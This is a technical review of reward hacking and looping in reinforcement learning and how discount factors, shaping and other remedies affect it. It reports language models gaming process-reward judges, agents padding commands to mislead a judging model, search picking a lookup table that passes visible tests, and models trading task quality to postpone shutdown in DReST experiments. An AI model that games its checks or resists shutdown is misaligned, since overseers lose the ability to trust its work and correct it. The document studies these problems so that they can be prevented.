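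Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute much of the reward hacking with process rewards to summing those rewards over the remaining steps. They instead use the lowest score among those steps, with γ set to 1. An extra step can lower this minimum but never raise it, so a model gains nothing by padding its output, whatever the length.

The experiments tested both versions on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with about 8,000 mathematics problems. With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the model's average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. With the minimum, the average reached 49.3 per cent, or 53.3 per cent when the model was also rewarded for right answers on a tenth of the problems.

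The difference is large, but the collapse came from how the judging model scored steps, not from padding. It gave high scores to steps that only discussed the problem and lower ones to attempts at solving it, which often contained mistakes, so the model being trained learned to think about the problem without solving it. This resembles a loop in one respect, since the model collects reward along the way and never gets to the end, but Cheng and colleagues don't report that the number of steps grew. They also didn't try the sum with different discount factors, so a lower one might have softened the collapse.

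Removing the reason to add steps didn't end the reward hacking either. With process rewards alone, the version with the minimum broke down after about 270 updates, when the model began to give empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." The judging model rated these highly because it scores each step without information about whether anything follows. A lower discount factor would not discourage these replies, because they are already very short.

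In another run, with the process rewards doubled, a different model collapsed within five updates. Some of its responses had become long and extremely repetitive but still ended in the right answer, so they earned the full reward for correctness. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such responses no reward for correctness, but this didn't help much because the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed. The run used the minimum of the step scores rather than their sum, so summing can't explain the repetition.

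### Agents that pad their work with commands

For agents that use tools, padding means running commands that achieve nothing. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair software and carry out command-line tasks. Each run earned a reward α for its final result and a reward β for each stage whose aim the agent achieved, such as reproducing a fault or checking a repair. A language model helped judge whether the agent had achieved these aims, and an agent could mislead it by appearing to do the work. For example, if a stage called for repeated attempts at a repair, the agent could just run the same test several times.

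To prevent this, Wang and colleagues added the γ reward. Here γ is the next label after α and β, not the discount factor. The γ reward is −1 for a step that breaks one of six rules and 0 for any other step, so adding steps can't increase its total.

Three of the rules cover commands with no effect: those that only wait or exit, those that only print fixed text, and scripts that only print fixed values. Two others bar an agent from running the same command three times in a row and from rerunning a command within a stage if the agent has changed nothing since. The last rule covers steps that contain only reasoning, except for the final step.

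Wang and colleagues then repeated a short training run on software repair without these penalties. The agent made 18.7 per cent more tool calls than it did with the penalties, and it ran 66.8 per cent more repeated commands than the same model had before training. It also solved fewer of the 500 real software faults in SWE-Bench Verified, 49.4 per cent compared with 56.0 per cent. With the penalties, the repetition almost disappeared. This is good evidence of step inflation in a current language model, and it includes a count of the padding, which the studies of discount factors lack.

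Changing the discount factor couldn't have prevented the extra commands, because the training formula doesn't include one. Each step's credit comes from the result of the run, the verdict on the step's stage and the step's own penalty, and the formula doesn't add up the rewards of later steps. The extra commands increased the credit only because they could turn an unfavourable verdict into a favourable one.

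### Longer searches find more exploits

Reward hacking can also increase with the number of steps when no one is training the model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which coding agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. At each step, an agent proposed a change, measured the program's speed in isolation, and built on the versions that scored well. Zhao and colleagues then measured whether the faster program also sped up training a complete AI model, which was the real aim.

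After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a measured gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain. After 100 steps, the gap was 57.8 points. Zhao and colleagues think the agents found most of the real improvements early, and that the later search increasingly selected changes that only improved the measurement.

Their larger experiment, on 30 programming tasks, gave a more mixed result. The gap there was the share of visible tests a program passed minus the share of hidden tests it passed. More search didn't close the gap, which grew in several settings but stayed fairly flat with one search method. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search later selected a lookup table of stored answers over the compiler, though the table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none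 of the hidden ones.

These findings concern the length of the horizon, not discounting. The models were fixed, so there was no learning for a discount factor to affect, and the agents weren't earning reward for each step. They had more attempts, and the search kept whatever scored best. A lower discount factor wouldn't reduce the number of attempts.

### Which discount factors do people use?

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, γ is usually 0.9 to 0.99, and in tractography 0.5 most often performed best. The paper describes a lower γ as a simple and largely unexplored way to limit the length of responses. One deliberate exception to setting γ to 1 is MONA, which makes a model ignore the rewards of later steps entirely.

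The usual argument for γ = 1 is that the reward comes at the end of the output and has to reach the beginning. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) considers starting with a lower discount factor and raising it to 1 during training, but rejects the idea because the lower factor would suppress the reward for a correct answer, which is what training is meant to improve. The paper does not test this, but the scores Yeo and colleagues report for discount factors of 0.999 and 0.99 support it.

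Discount factors below 1 are more common for agents that use tools over several turns, because an episode may have only a few dozen steps. *Back to the Definition* (2026) varies the discount factor for agents on two standard tests, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) and WebShop (shopping on a simulated website). As γ increased from 0.8 to 0.99, the score rose from 95.6 to 96.9 on ALFWorld and from 76.3 to 81.0 on WebShop, with one small dip along the way. The effect is modest, and the comparison doesn't include γ = 1.

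In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. Their agents carried out tasks across several simulated apps, such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. After each turn, a program checked what fraction of the task was complete, and the agent earned a reward proportional to the change in that fraction. It also earned a reward of 1 for finishing the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs, for their method and for GiGPO, an earlier method with a default γ of 0.95.

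| Size of model (parameters) | ProCredit, γ = 1 | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 71.5 | 68.5 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| 9 billion | 78.2 | 68.2 | 75.3 | 69.8 |
| 35 billion | 78.7 | 65.1 | 74.4 | 57.0 |

The lower discount factor did worse in all six comparisons. The differences for the smallest model were within the variation between runs, but those for the largest were 13 and 17 points.

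Ma and colleagues explain this as a penalty on length. At γ = 0.95, the reward for finishing is worth 0.63 on the first turn of a ten-turn run and 0.23 on the first turn of a thirty-turn run. When several attempts at the same task succeed, training therefore favours the shortest. With ProCredit at 0.95, the 4-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models took 9 and 20 per cent fewer turns, respectively, than models trained by a standard method without discounting. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard tasks, where the agents had learned to skip necessary steps.

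A lower discount factor shortens what a language model does, but in this experiment it cut useful work. There was little padding to remove, because a turn that changed nothing earned nothing and an agent that undid a step lost what it had gained. Testing whether a lower discount factor deters padding would require training models at several discount factors, with a reward that increases with extra steps, and counting the repetition. Yeo and colleagues came closest to this test, but they measured accuracy rather than repetition.

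## Can the reward or the task be changed so that looping no longer pays?

A lower discount factor reduces the present value of every distant reward, including the reward for finishing. A designer can instead leave γ high and change the task, the reward or the way the agent learns. These remedies differ most in what the designer must know before training starts.

### Letting the reward continue after the goal

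Knox and Stone made their maze a continuing task, so reaching the goal no longer cut off future rewards. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start and carried on, and the learning program included rewards from later trips in the return. The trainers still saw separate runs.

Making the task continuing helps with generous trainers because a general habit of praising works roughly like a constant added to every reward. In a continuing task, an added constant c raises every policy's return by c/(1−γ), so the ranking of policies doesn't change. At γ = 0.99, a constant of 0.5 adds 50 to the return of both an agent that loops and one that keeps going back to the goal. In an episodic task, only the looping agent would get the full 50, because reaching the goal ends the episode.

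A loop that gives more reward than the constant can still have the higher return. In the earlier example, an agent can stay in a loop for a reward of 1 per step or collect a bonus of 10 beside it. If the bonus now sends the agent back to the start, and a full round trip takes N steps with no other reward, repeated trips have a return of 10/(1−γᴺ), compared with 1/(1−γ) for the loop. When the trip takes ten steps or fewer, the trips are better at every γ below 1. When it takes twenty, the loop is better if γ is above about 0.918, and for very long trips this threshold approaches 0.9, as in the episodic version. With a high γ, the designer therefore needs to know that a trip to the goal gives more reward per step than any loop.

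Knox and Stone repeated their maze experiment with this one change, recruiting 25 trainers for each of the same five discount factors and keeping 20 to 23 per group after exclusions. The share of agents that reached the water five times within 300 steps was similar for every γ below 1, and highest at 0.99. In the episodic maze, half the agents had already failed at γ = 0.9.

Fewer agents succeeded at γ = 1, where the return of an endless task can be infinite. The difference from 0.99 was only marginal (p = 0.0574), and no other pair of groups differed significantly. Groups of about 20 are too small to rule out moderate differences. The experiment shows that a high discount factor no longer seriously hurt the agents, but it doesn't show that 0.99 is better than 0.

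The link between praise and failure seen in the episodic maze also disappeared in the continuing maze, where more successful agents tended to receive more praise. This trend was significant at γ = 0, 0.7 and 0.9.

### Agents that learn mainly about nearby states

Knox and Stone's planner updated every square of the maze between steps, which is impossible in a large task. They therefore tested a second planner that simulated 40-step walks from the agent's current square, so nearby squares got most of the updates. With γ at 0.99, groups of 18 to 22 people trained agents until each agent had reached the water ten times or taken 450 steps.

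In the continuing maze, far fewer agents reached the water ten times with the local planner than with the full planner (p = 0.0001). The median number of steps before an agent first found the water rose from 70 to 250.

Knox and Stone again blame the trainers' praise. All values start at 0, and mostly positive rewards raise the values of the squares the planner updates. Distant squares stay at 0, so they seem worse than familiar ones, and the agent stays where it is. The trainer then has no chance to praise moves near the water. The local planner also made fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubt this mattered much, because four times as many updates would have extended its exhaustive search by less than one step.

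With the local planner, the continuing maze had no significant advantage over the episodic one. Of the agents that made a perfect run early, 4 of 11 later went back to a longer route in the continuing maze, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic one, which is only weak evidence of a benefit (p = 0.09). Higher initial values would make the agents explore more, but Knox and Stone warn that an agent exploring against its trainer's wishes would seem unable to learn.

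The result was similar for the mountain car. Knox and Stone took the 19 reward models from their first experiment and sent the car back to the start whenever it reached the goal. At γ = 0.99, the car reached the goal an average of 153 steps sooner per episode than in the episodic version. But performance still declined steadily above γ = 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. The decline could be due to the learning algorithm, which here also updated mainly nearby states, or to the feedback, which came from people who had trained a myopic agent.

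Knox and Stone also made a continuing version of the maze with the added trap, a pit closer to the start than the water. In this version, falling into the pit sent the robot back to the start instead of ending the episode. With 14 to 16 trainers per group and γ at 0.99, the full planner again did much better in the continuing maze than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001 for reaching the water ten times), while the local planner did about equally well in both. Making a task continuing is therefore well supported as a remedy for small tasks that an agent can plan in full, but doubtful for larger ones.

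### Shaping rewards that cancel round a loop

Designers often create loops by adding shaping rewards, as with the bicycle. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping reward that avoids this. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, restate their result and extend it. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra

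F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At γ = 1, the extra reward for each step is the change in potential. A loop ends at the same potential where it began, so the extra rewards for one round add up to zero. With this shaping, an agent riding a bicycle would lose as much reward by moving away from the goal as it had gained by approaching it.

With γ below 1, something is left over. The discounted sum for a round of n steps that starts and ends in state s is

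γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1−γⁿ)Φ(s)

Repeating the round forever gives a total shaping reward of −Φ(s). Every other policy that starts in s and continues forever gets the same total, so the shaping reward doesn't favour any of these policies over the others.

A loop can still earn positive shaping reward at every step. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, γ is 0.95, and the agent is ten steps away. Standing still forever earns 0.95 × (−10) + 10 = 0.5 per step, for a discounted return of 10. Walking straight to the goal, where the potential is 0, also gives a discounted shaping return of 10. Standing still therefore has no advantage, even though it is a positive circuit by Knox and Stone's definition.

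This balance depends on using the same γ in the formula as in the agent's return. If the designer raises the agent's γ to 0.99 but leaves 0.95 in the formula, standing still earns a shaping return of 50, while walking to the goal earns about 11.8. The shaping then creates a loop unless the goal itself brings a large reward.

The original proof covered tasks that never end and tasks with a single terminal state. In other episodic tasks, the shaping reward changes the return of a whole episode by

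γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and s_N the last, after N steps. The agent can't change the starting state, but it can affect where and when it finishes. With γ = 1 and two exits whose potentials are 5 and 0, it gets 5 more for leaving by the first exit, whichever one the designer prefers. A negative potential at the end can also reward delay. At γ = 0.95, a final potential of −10 costs the agent 6 points after ten steps but only 0.06 after a hundred.

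In 2017, Grześ proposed setting the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in. The discounted shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. An agent that has reached a high potential has to give it back wherever the episode ends, so the loss at the last step is not a penalty for finishing the task.

Ma and colleagues use the same kind of cancellation for their app-using agents, with the completed fraction of the task as the potential. At γ = 1, two successful runs earn the same total, no matter how many idle turns each contains. The final potential is 1 for a completed task and lower for a partial one, so the reward favours runs that get further.

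Forbes and colleagues apply the idea to rewards for curiosity, which can also cause loops. They cite an agent that earned reward for seeing things it couldn't predict and became "addicted" to a screen showing random images. They show that almost any reward of this type already has the right form at every step except the last, so correcting the last step is enough to preserve the best policies. In two small test environments, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, their method kept agents from settling on a worse policy.

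To use potential-based shaping, a designer must know the agent's γ and control the potential at the end of each episode. The potentials needn't be accurate, since poor ones can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. For the same reason, if the original reward already favours a loop, as the score in the boat race did, looping is still the best policy after shaping.

### One-time bonuses and penalties for each step

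The simplest way to stop an agent from collecting a reward repeatedly is to give that reward only once. The boat would have gained nothing by staying in the lagoon if the targets there had not reappeared. The designer has to know which rewards the agent could collect again. The agent also has to observe which rewards are left, because otherwise the same position can be worth a lot on one visit and nothing on the next, which makes its value hard to learn.

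A one-time bonus can still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) gave a simulated robot arm a one-time bonus of 50 for staying in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. A standard learning algorithm learned to collect the bonus and did worse at the intended task. Very large bonuses can also disrupt learning. In tractography, the bonus of 100 for reaching grey matter had this effect, and scoring the whole path worked better.

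A penalty for each step can make a loop's net reward negative. If the loop gives an average reward of r per step, the penalty must be larger than r. The designer must therefore know roughly how much reward the best loop gives per step, because a penalty that is too small won't stop the looping. A penalty that is too large can lead the agent to end the episode in any way it can.

Knox and Stone reject making all human reward negative because it works only if every terminal state is a goal. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a pit is 3 steps away, and the goal is 19 steps away. At γ = 1, the agent gets −3 for falling into the pit and −19 for walking to the goal, so it prefers the pit unless the goal brings a bonus of more than 16. A lower discount factor makes this failure more likely because the goal's bonus arrives late and is discounted more heavily. At γ = 0.9, the bonus has to be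 about 40.

Designers can limit the side effects by penalising only some behaviour. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a training method for AI agents that carry out long research tasks using text and images. It penalises idling, looping and reaching the length limit only in unsuccessful runs, so a successful agent may finish early or keep researching. However, repeated searches reduce the reward even when the answer is right.

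*Long-MDR* also prevents the reward for a valid run from falling below zero. If an agent makes several tool calls in one round, which the rules forbid, the whole run receives zero reward. If valid runs could receive negative rewards, an agent with a poor run could raise its reward to zero by breaking this rule. However, once a valid run's reward has fallen to zero, more looping does not reduce it further.

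### Making the agent neutral about how long it runs

Looping often earns an agent more reward because a longer episode gives it more chances to collect reward. A method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) removes this advantage by comparing an agent's result only with the best possible result for an episode of the same length. DReST is meant to prevent a related problem, that an AI system might resist being shut down so that it can keep earning reward.

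In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tested the method on small boards with coins. In their main example, an episode lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to eight. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. An ordinary agent learns to press the button almost every time.

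With DReST, the agent plays the same board 64 times in a row. In the i-th episode, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in an episode of the length it chose, so the best short episode and the best long one both start with a reward of 1. k is the number of available lengths (2 in this example), and a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. λ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the reward when the agent repeats a length, whereas γ reduces rewards that arrive later.

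With λ = 0.9, an agent that always presses the button gets only about 4 per cent of the normal reward by the 64th episode. For an agent that has chosen both lengths equally often, the reward multiplier is 1. The agent can't observe or remember which episode it is in, so it can't alternate between the lengths, which would otherwise be a good strategy. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible within it.

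Neutrality ranges from 0, when the agent always chooses the same length, to 1, when it chooses between two lengths evenly. Usefulness is the reward the agent collects as a fraction of the most it could have collected at the length it chose. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) later used two common learning algorithms (PPO and A2C) to train neural networks on 976 boards, then tested the networks on 200 boards with new designs.

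| Agents | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, one board | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO, new boards | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C, new boards | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The neural networks trained with DReST were more useful on the new boards but less useful on the boards they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from memorising the training boards.

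*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports results for a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained on written versions of the task. That model chose the longer episode in 436 of 1,000 test questions, while a model trained with ordinary reward chose it every time. An updated account with the same title covers two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tests whether they would give something up to postpone a shutdown.

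In one test question, the model is drafting a speech. It has a 60 per cent chance of being shut down early, which gives a score of 4, and a 40 per cent chance of being shut down late, which gives a score of 9. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30 per cent by accepting one point less in both cases. This trade raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, even though it makes the speech worse whether shutdown comes early or late. DReST training roughly halved the average probability of making the trade in such questions. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23.

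None of these experiments tests looping. Each coin disappears once the agent collects it, so the boards contain no positive circuit. DReST trains the agent to be neutral about episode length, but the agent can still prefer a loop within an episode of a given length. If the boat could either finish the race after one minute or keep going until a time limit of ten minutes, a perfectly neutral agent would finish in half of its episodes. In the other half, it would do whatever scored best in ten minutes, which might well be circling the lagoon.

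In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutral agents also give up the benefits of longer episodes. An agent presses the button only half the time, however many more coins it could collect by pressing it. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. They cite Thornley's theoretical argument that, in an uncertain world, such agents would act as if they had no influence over when they were shut down, and could still be useful. They plan to test this.

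A designer who uses DReST must know how many lengths are available and roughly how much reward is possible for each. Thornley and colleagues tested how rough the estimate can be by leaving out the division by m. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A long loop can easily earn more than ten times as much as finishing, so the designer would need a better estimate or a lower λ.

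### Penalising known exploits

When a designer knows how an agent might cheat, the most direct remedy is to penalise that behaviour. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this on a five-by-five board with four patches of dirt and a bin. A cleaning robot has 40 steps to carry the dirt to the bin, one patch at a time, but it can also cover the dirt with a rug. A simple sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so it counts covered squares as well as clean ones.

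Osei trained one agent with the change in the sensor's count as its reward, plus potential-based shaping to guide it towards the dirt and the bin. After 500 episodes, the count reached 23 out of a possible 24, but the agent had delivered nothing to the bin. This was not a loop, because each patch of dirt could raise the count only once. So even with one-time rewards and potential-based shaping, an agent can still hack a reward that measures the wrong thing.

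A second agent received a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. In its final run after 800 episodes, it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches, and the count again reached 23. Both agents had γ = 0.95, so the discount factor doesn't explain the difference.

Osei also proves that, on this board, the rise in the sensor's count always equals the number of patches delivered plus the number of exploits, where an exploit is either covering a patch or ending the episode while holding one. If a program stopped the robot from committing more than K exploits, the number of deliveries would therefore be at most K less than the rise in the count. The experiment used penalties instead of a limit, so its agent had no such guarantee.

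The reported numbers for the first agent don't quite fit the proof. The count starts at 20, so a final count of 23 means the agent dealt with three patches, but Osei's check of the formula uses two. The second agent's numbers do fit, and they include one patch that it picked up but never delivered. By the study's definition, the second agent still committed one exploit.

Discounting may have contributed to this. The agent gets a reward of 1 as soon as it picks up dirt, while the penalty for still carrying it comes only at the end. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is at least 14 steps away is discounted to less than 1, so the agent can gain by picking up dirt early even if it never delivers it. A lower discount factor would weaken the penalty further. The agent also couldn't observe how many steps were left.

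The evidence for the remedy is limited. Osei used a single layout. The second agent also learned from 20 demonstration episodes, which supplied half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's performance fell back towards that of the first agent. The demonstrations may therefore have mattered as much as the penalties. A designer using this method must know the exploits in advance, be able to detect each one, and perhaps also have demonstrations of the intended behaviour.

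### Filtering what the agent learns from

Opryshko and colleagues instead try to stop an agent that has come across an exploit from learning it. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), checks a new experience before adding it to the agent's training data. An experience is one step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

The program makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then simulates both and estimates their returns, using what the original agent has learned about rewards and values. If the copy with the new experience has a lower estimated return, the program discards the experience and restarts the episode.

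Suppose an agent has learned to value moving a box upwards, then discovers a button that gives 5 points. A copy that learns from the button press may spend its time at the button and neglect the box. The program scores this copy using the original agent's estimates, which don't yet include a high reward for the button, so the copy gets a worse score and the program rejects the experience.

This is close to one of the four small boards in the experiments, where an ordinary agent repeatedly presses the 5-point button and moves the box down in the process, a positive circuit that works against its task. The experiments also include three simulated robots with faulty rewards, making seven tasks in total. Over ten training runs per task, ordinary agents exploited the faulty rewards in all seven, while agents using MCVL did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. When the researchers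 changed the board with the box so that pressing the button no longer interfered with moving the box up, MCVL accepted every experience and the agent learned the best policy.

Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the estimated returns are always within ε of the true ones, accepting an experience can lower the true return of the trained copy by at most 2ε, compared with leaving the experience out. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees that ε is small. On one board, an agent can step into a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato plant. The method works there only if the simulations track which plants have really been watered.

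The checks take a lot of computation because each one involves training and simulating two copies. The program therefore runs them only when a reward differs noticeably from the agent's prediction.

The method also needs initial training data that contains no reward hacking. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the faulty rewards. On the boards, random moves would soon have led to the exploits, so Opryshko and colleagues collected the data on versions without them, which required knowing what to remove. The need for clean initial data would be a problem for agents that learn from human praise. If trainers reward every good step from the beginning, the first data already contains the positive circuit, and the agent's own estimates will favour it.

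## What does short-sightedness cost, and can the cost be avoided?

Unlike many other remedies, lowering the discount factor γ doesn't require the designer to know where the loops are. But a lower γ also reduces the weight of distant rewards that the agent ought to pursue. This may be why language models trained at low discount factors dropped promising approaches too early. In some tasks, a very low γ also brings the looping back.

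### Small rewards now or a large one later

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, built a task that isolates the reward an agent loses by being short-sighted. At every step, the agent can take a reward of 4, which sends it back to the start, or move one place along a chain for no reward. The sixth move in a row along the chain earns 1,000 and returns the agent to the start. The agent knows these rules in advance, so it has nothing to learn. It plans by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead.

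Lamont and colleagues ran the agent for 200 steps at each discount factor γ from 0.1 to 1, in increments of 0.1. At 0.4 and below, the agent always took the small reward and collected a total reward of 792. At 0.6 and above, it completed the chain 33 times and collected 33,000, about 42 times as much. At 0.5, its behavior varied between the two.

Lamont and colleagues think the agent wavered because the two options had similar discounted values, which a rough search can't tell apart, but an exact calculation doesn't support this. The six small rewards are worth 4(1 + γ + … + γ⁵) and the large one is worth 1,000γ⁵, so the large reward is better whenever γ is above about 0.36. At 0.5 it is worth about four times as much. The search probably undervalued the large reward because only one exact sequence of six moves can reach it. An agent with a short horizon can therefore lose more reward in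 practice than the formula predicts.

The factor of 42 depends on the rewards chosen for the task, so it doesn't indicate how large the loss would be elsewhere. The sudden change between γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.6, from losing almost everything to losing nothing, is more informative because it shows that a designer who lowers γ gradually may see no harm until the loss is already large.

The same experiment included hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+κt). With κ at 1.8, the agent planned to take one more small reward and then set out along the chain. After each reward it changed the plan to take another first, so it never set out. Lamont and colleagues found no such changes of plan with a constant γ, which keeps the relative weight of two rewards the same as they get closer.

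### How close to 1 is close enough?

For tasks with a single reward of 1 for success at the end, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a bound on the harm that discounting can do. If an episode ends in success after T steps, its return is γᵀ. If no episode lasts longer than H steps, a policy's expected return is at most its probability of success and at least γᴴ times that probability. To keep the gap between the two below ξ for every policy, it is enough to choose

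γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H)

With H = 100 and ξ = 0.05, this gives γ ≥ 0.95^0.01, or about 0.9995. The policy with the highest discounted return is then at most five percentage points less likely to succeed than the best policy available.

That discount factor has an effective horizon of about 1,950 steps, almost twenty times the length of the longest episode. A designer who matches the horizon to the episode would choose 0.99, which can be too low. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe route that always succeeds after 100 steps and a risky one that succeeds half the time after 10. At γ = 0.99, the safe route has a value of 0.37 and the risky one 0.45, so the agent chooses the risky route.

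The bound covers the worst case, and a lower γ is often enough. In this example, the agent takes the safe route at any γ above about 0.992. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, discounting multiplies every policy's return by the same γᴴ and leaves the best policy unchanged, as Adalat and colleagues also prove. Discounting can therefore make the agent choose a worse policy only when episodes can end at different times.

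This advice conflicts with the advice for preventing loops. If the task also has a loop that pays 1 per step beside the goal, the bonus for finishing must be about 1,950 at γ = 0.9995 before the agent prefers to finish at once, compared with 10 at γ = 0.9.

### What agents learn about the goal

In the continuing version of Knox and Stone's maze, myopic agents reached the water about as often as agents with γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone then tested the agents that had reached it five times within 300 steps to see what else they had learned.

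Knox and Stone first started each agent from each of ten squares that were not on the shortest route, and gave it 100 steps to find the water. Agents trained at higher discount factors succeeded more often, and 18 of the 19 trained at 0.99 reached the water from all ten squares. Knox and Stone note that agents trained at different discount factors may have had different amounts of experience in those squares during training, which could explain part of the result.

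Then they put an obstacle two squares below the water, blocking the shortest route. Of the agents trained at γ = 0.99, 9 out of 19 found another way within 100 steps. Only 1 of 14 did at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none did below 0.9. The difference between 0.99 and 0.9 is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test). But the obstacle test included only agents that had already succeeded, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

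A fully myopic agent learns which move its trainer praised in each square but has no estimate of where those moves lead. If an obstacle blocks the praised move, the agent's reward model is of little help in finding another route. An agent with a high discount factor (γ) can combine the rewards near the water into a value for every square and work out a new route, but only if the trainer's rewards contain information about the goal. A trainer who praises every step along one route and punishes all other steps teaches only that route, whatever the discount factor. This may be why ten of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 failed.

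Knox and Stone suggest that a far-sighted agent might eventually find better policies than its trainer has in mind. A designer who lowers γ to prevent looping gives up that possibility and makes the agent somewhat less able to cope when the task changes.

### Rewriting the reward for a short horizon

Sometimes the designer has to use a lower γ because the learning algorithm becomes unstable at a high one. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) shows this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps. Tessler and Mannor trained it with TD3, which the tractography team also used. The robot's total undiscounted reward was highest at γ = 0.99 and much lower on either side.

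Their remedy is to keep γ low and change the reward. A second network learns a substitute reward by comparing pairs of stretches from the agent's earlier runs. It adjusts the substitute until the stretch with the higher original total also has the higher discounted total under the substitute. The agent trains on the substitute reward while the network is still learning it.

For any γ above 0, dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ gives a substitute reward that exactly cancels the discounting. But at γ = 0.5, this makes a reward at step 20 about a million times its original size. Many other substitute rewards also work, and the network is used to find one of those.

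| Discount factor γ | Hopper score, original reward | Hopper score, substitute reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |

The scores are averages over five training runs. At γ = 0.98 and 0.97, the substitute recovers much of the score lost to the shorter horizon. At 0.9 it recovers little, and scores vary widely between runs. It doesn't help at γ = 1, where the problem is instability. The method needs no extra experience, but it takes much more computation.

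At γ = 0, there is no guarantee that a substitute reward can rank every complete route correctly. Suppose an agent starting at A can go through B to C for a total of 2, through B to D for a total of −1, or directly to E for a total of 1. A fully myopic evaluation counts only the reward for the first move, so it scores both routes through B the same and can't rank E between them. Choosing well at each step is easier than ranking every complete route, so a myopic agent could still behave perfectly here if the substitute gave a higher reward for moving to B than to E, and then for moving to C than to D.

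Tessler and Mannor also tested a small board where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the far wall. Steps in a puddle in the middle give only −0.5. With γ below about 0.7, an ordinary agent stays in the puddle and gets a total reward of −11, while the best route gives −6.5. A low discount factor causes this kind of loop in tasks with negative rewards, and the substitute reward removes it without raising γ.

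The same method should do harm when a loop earns more of the original reward than the intended behaviour does, because it aims to reproduce the behaviour that is best without discounting. In the boat race, circling scored more than finishing, so a perfect substitute reward would teach even a short-sighted boat to circle. The method would remove the protection that a short horizon offered against such loops, along with the drawbacks of that horizon. Tessler and Mannor didn't test a faulty reward, but this follows from the method's aim.

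### An overseer's approval instead of the agent's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to restore only the foresight that an overseer agrees with. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state s, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Later rewards don't enter the objective, so the agent learns at γ = 0 with an altered reward. Trainers did something similar in Knox and Stone's maze experiment when they praised a myopic robot for steps towards the water.

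MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the high return. In ordinary training, the later reward reinforces the earlier step that made it possible. MONA doesn't let later rewards reinforce earlier steps, so the agent has no incentive to set up a hack for later, even one the overseer would never have noticed.

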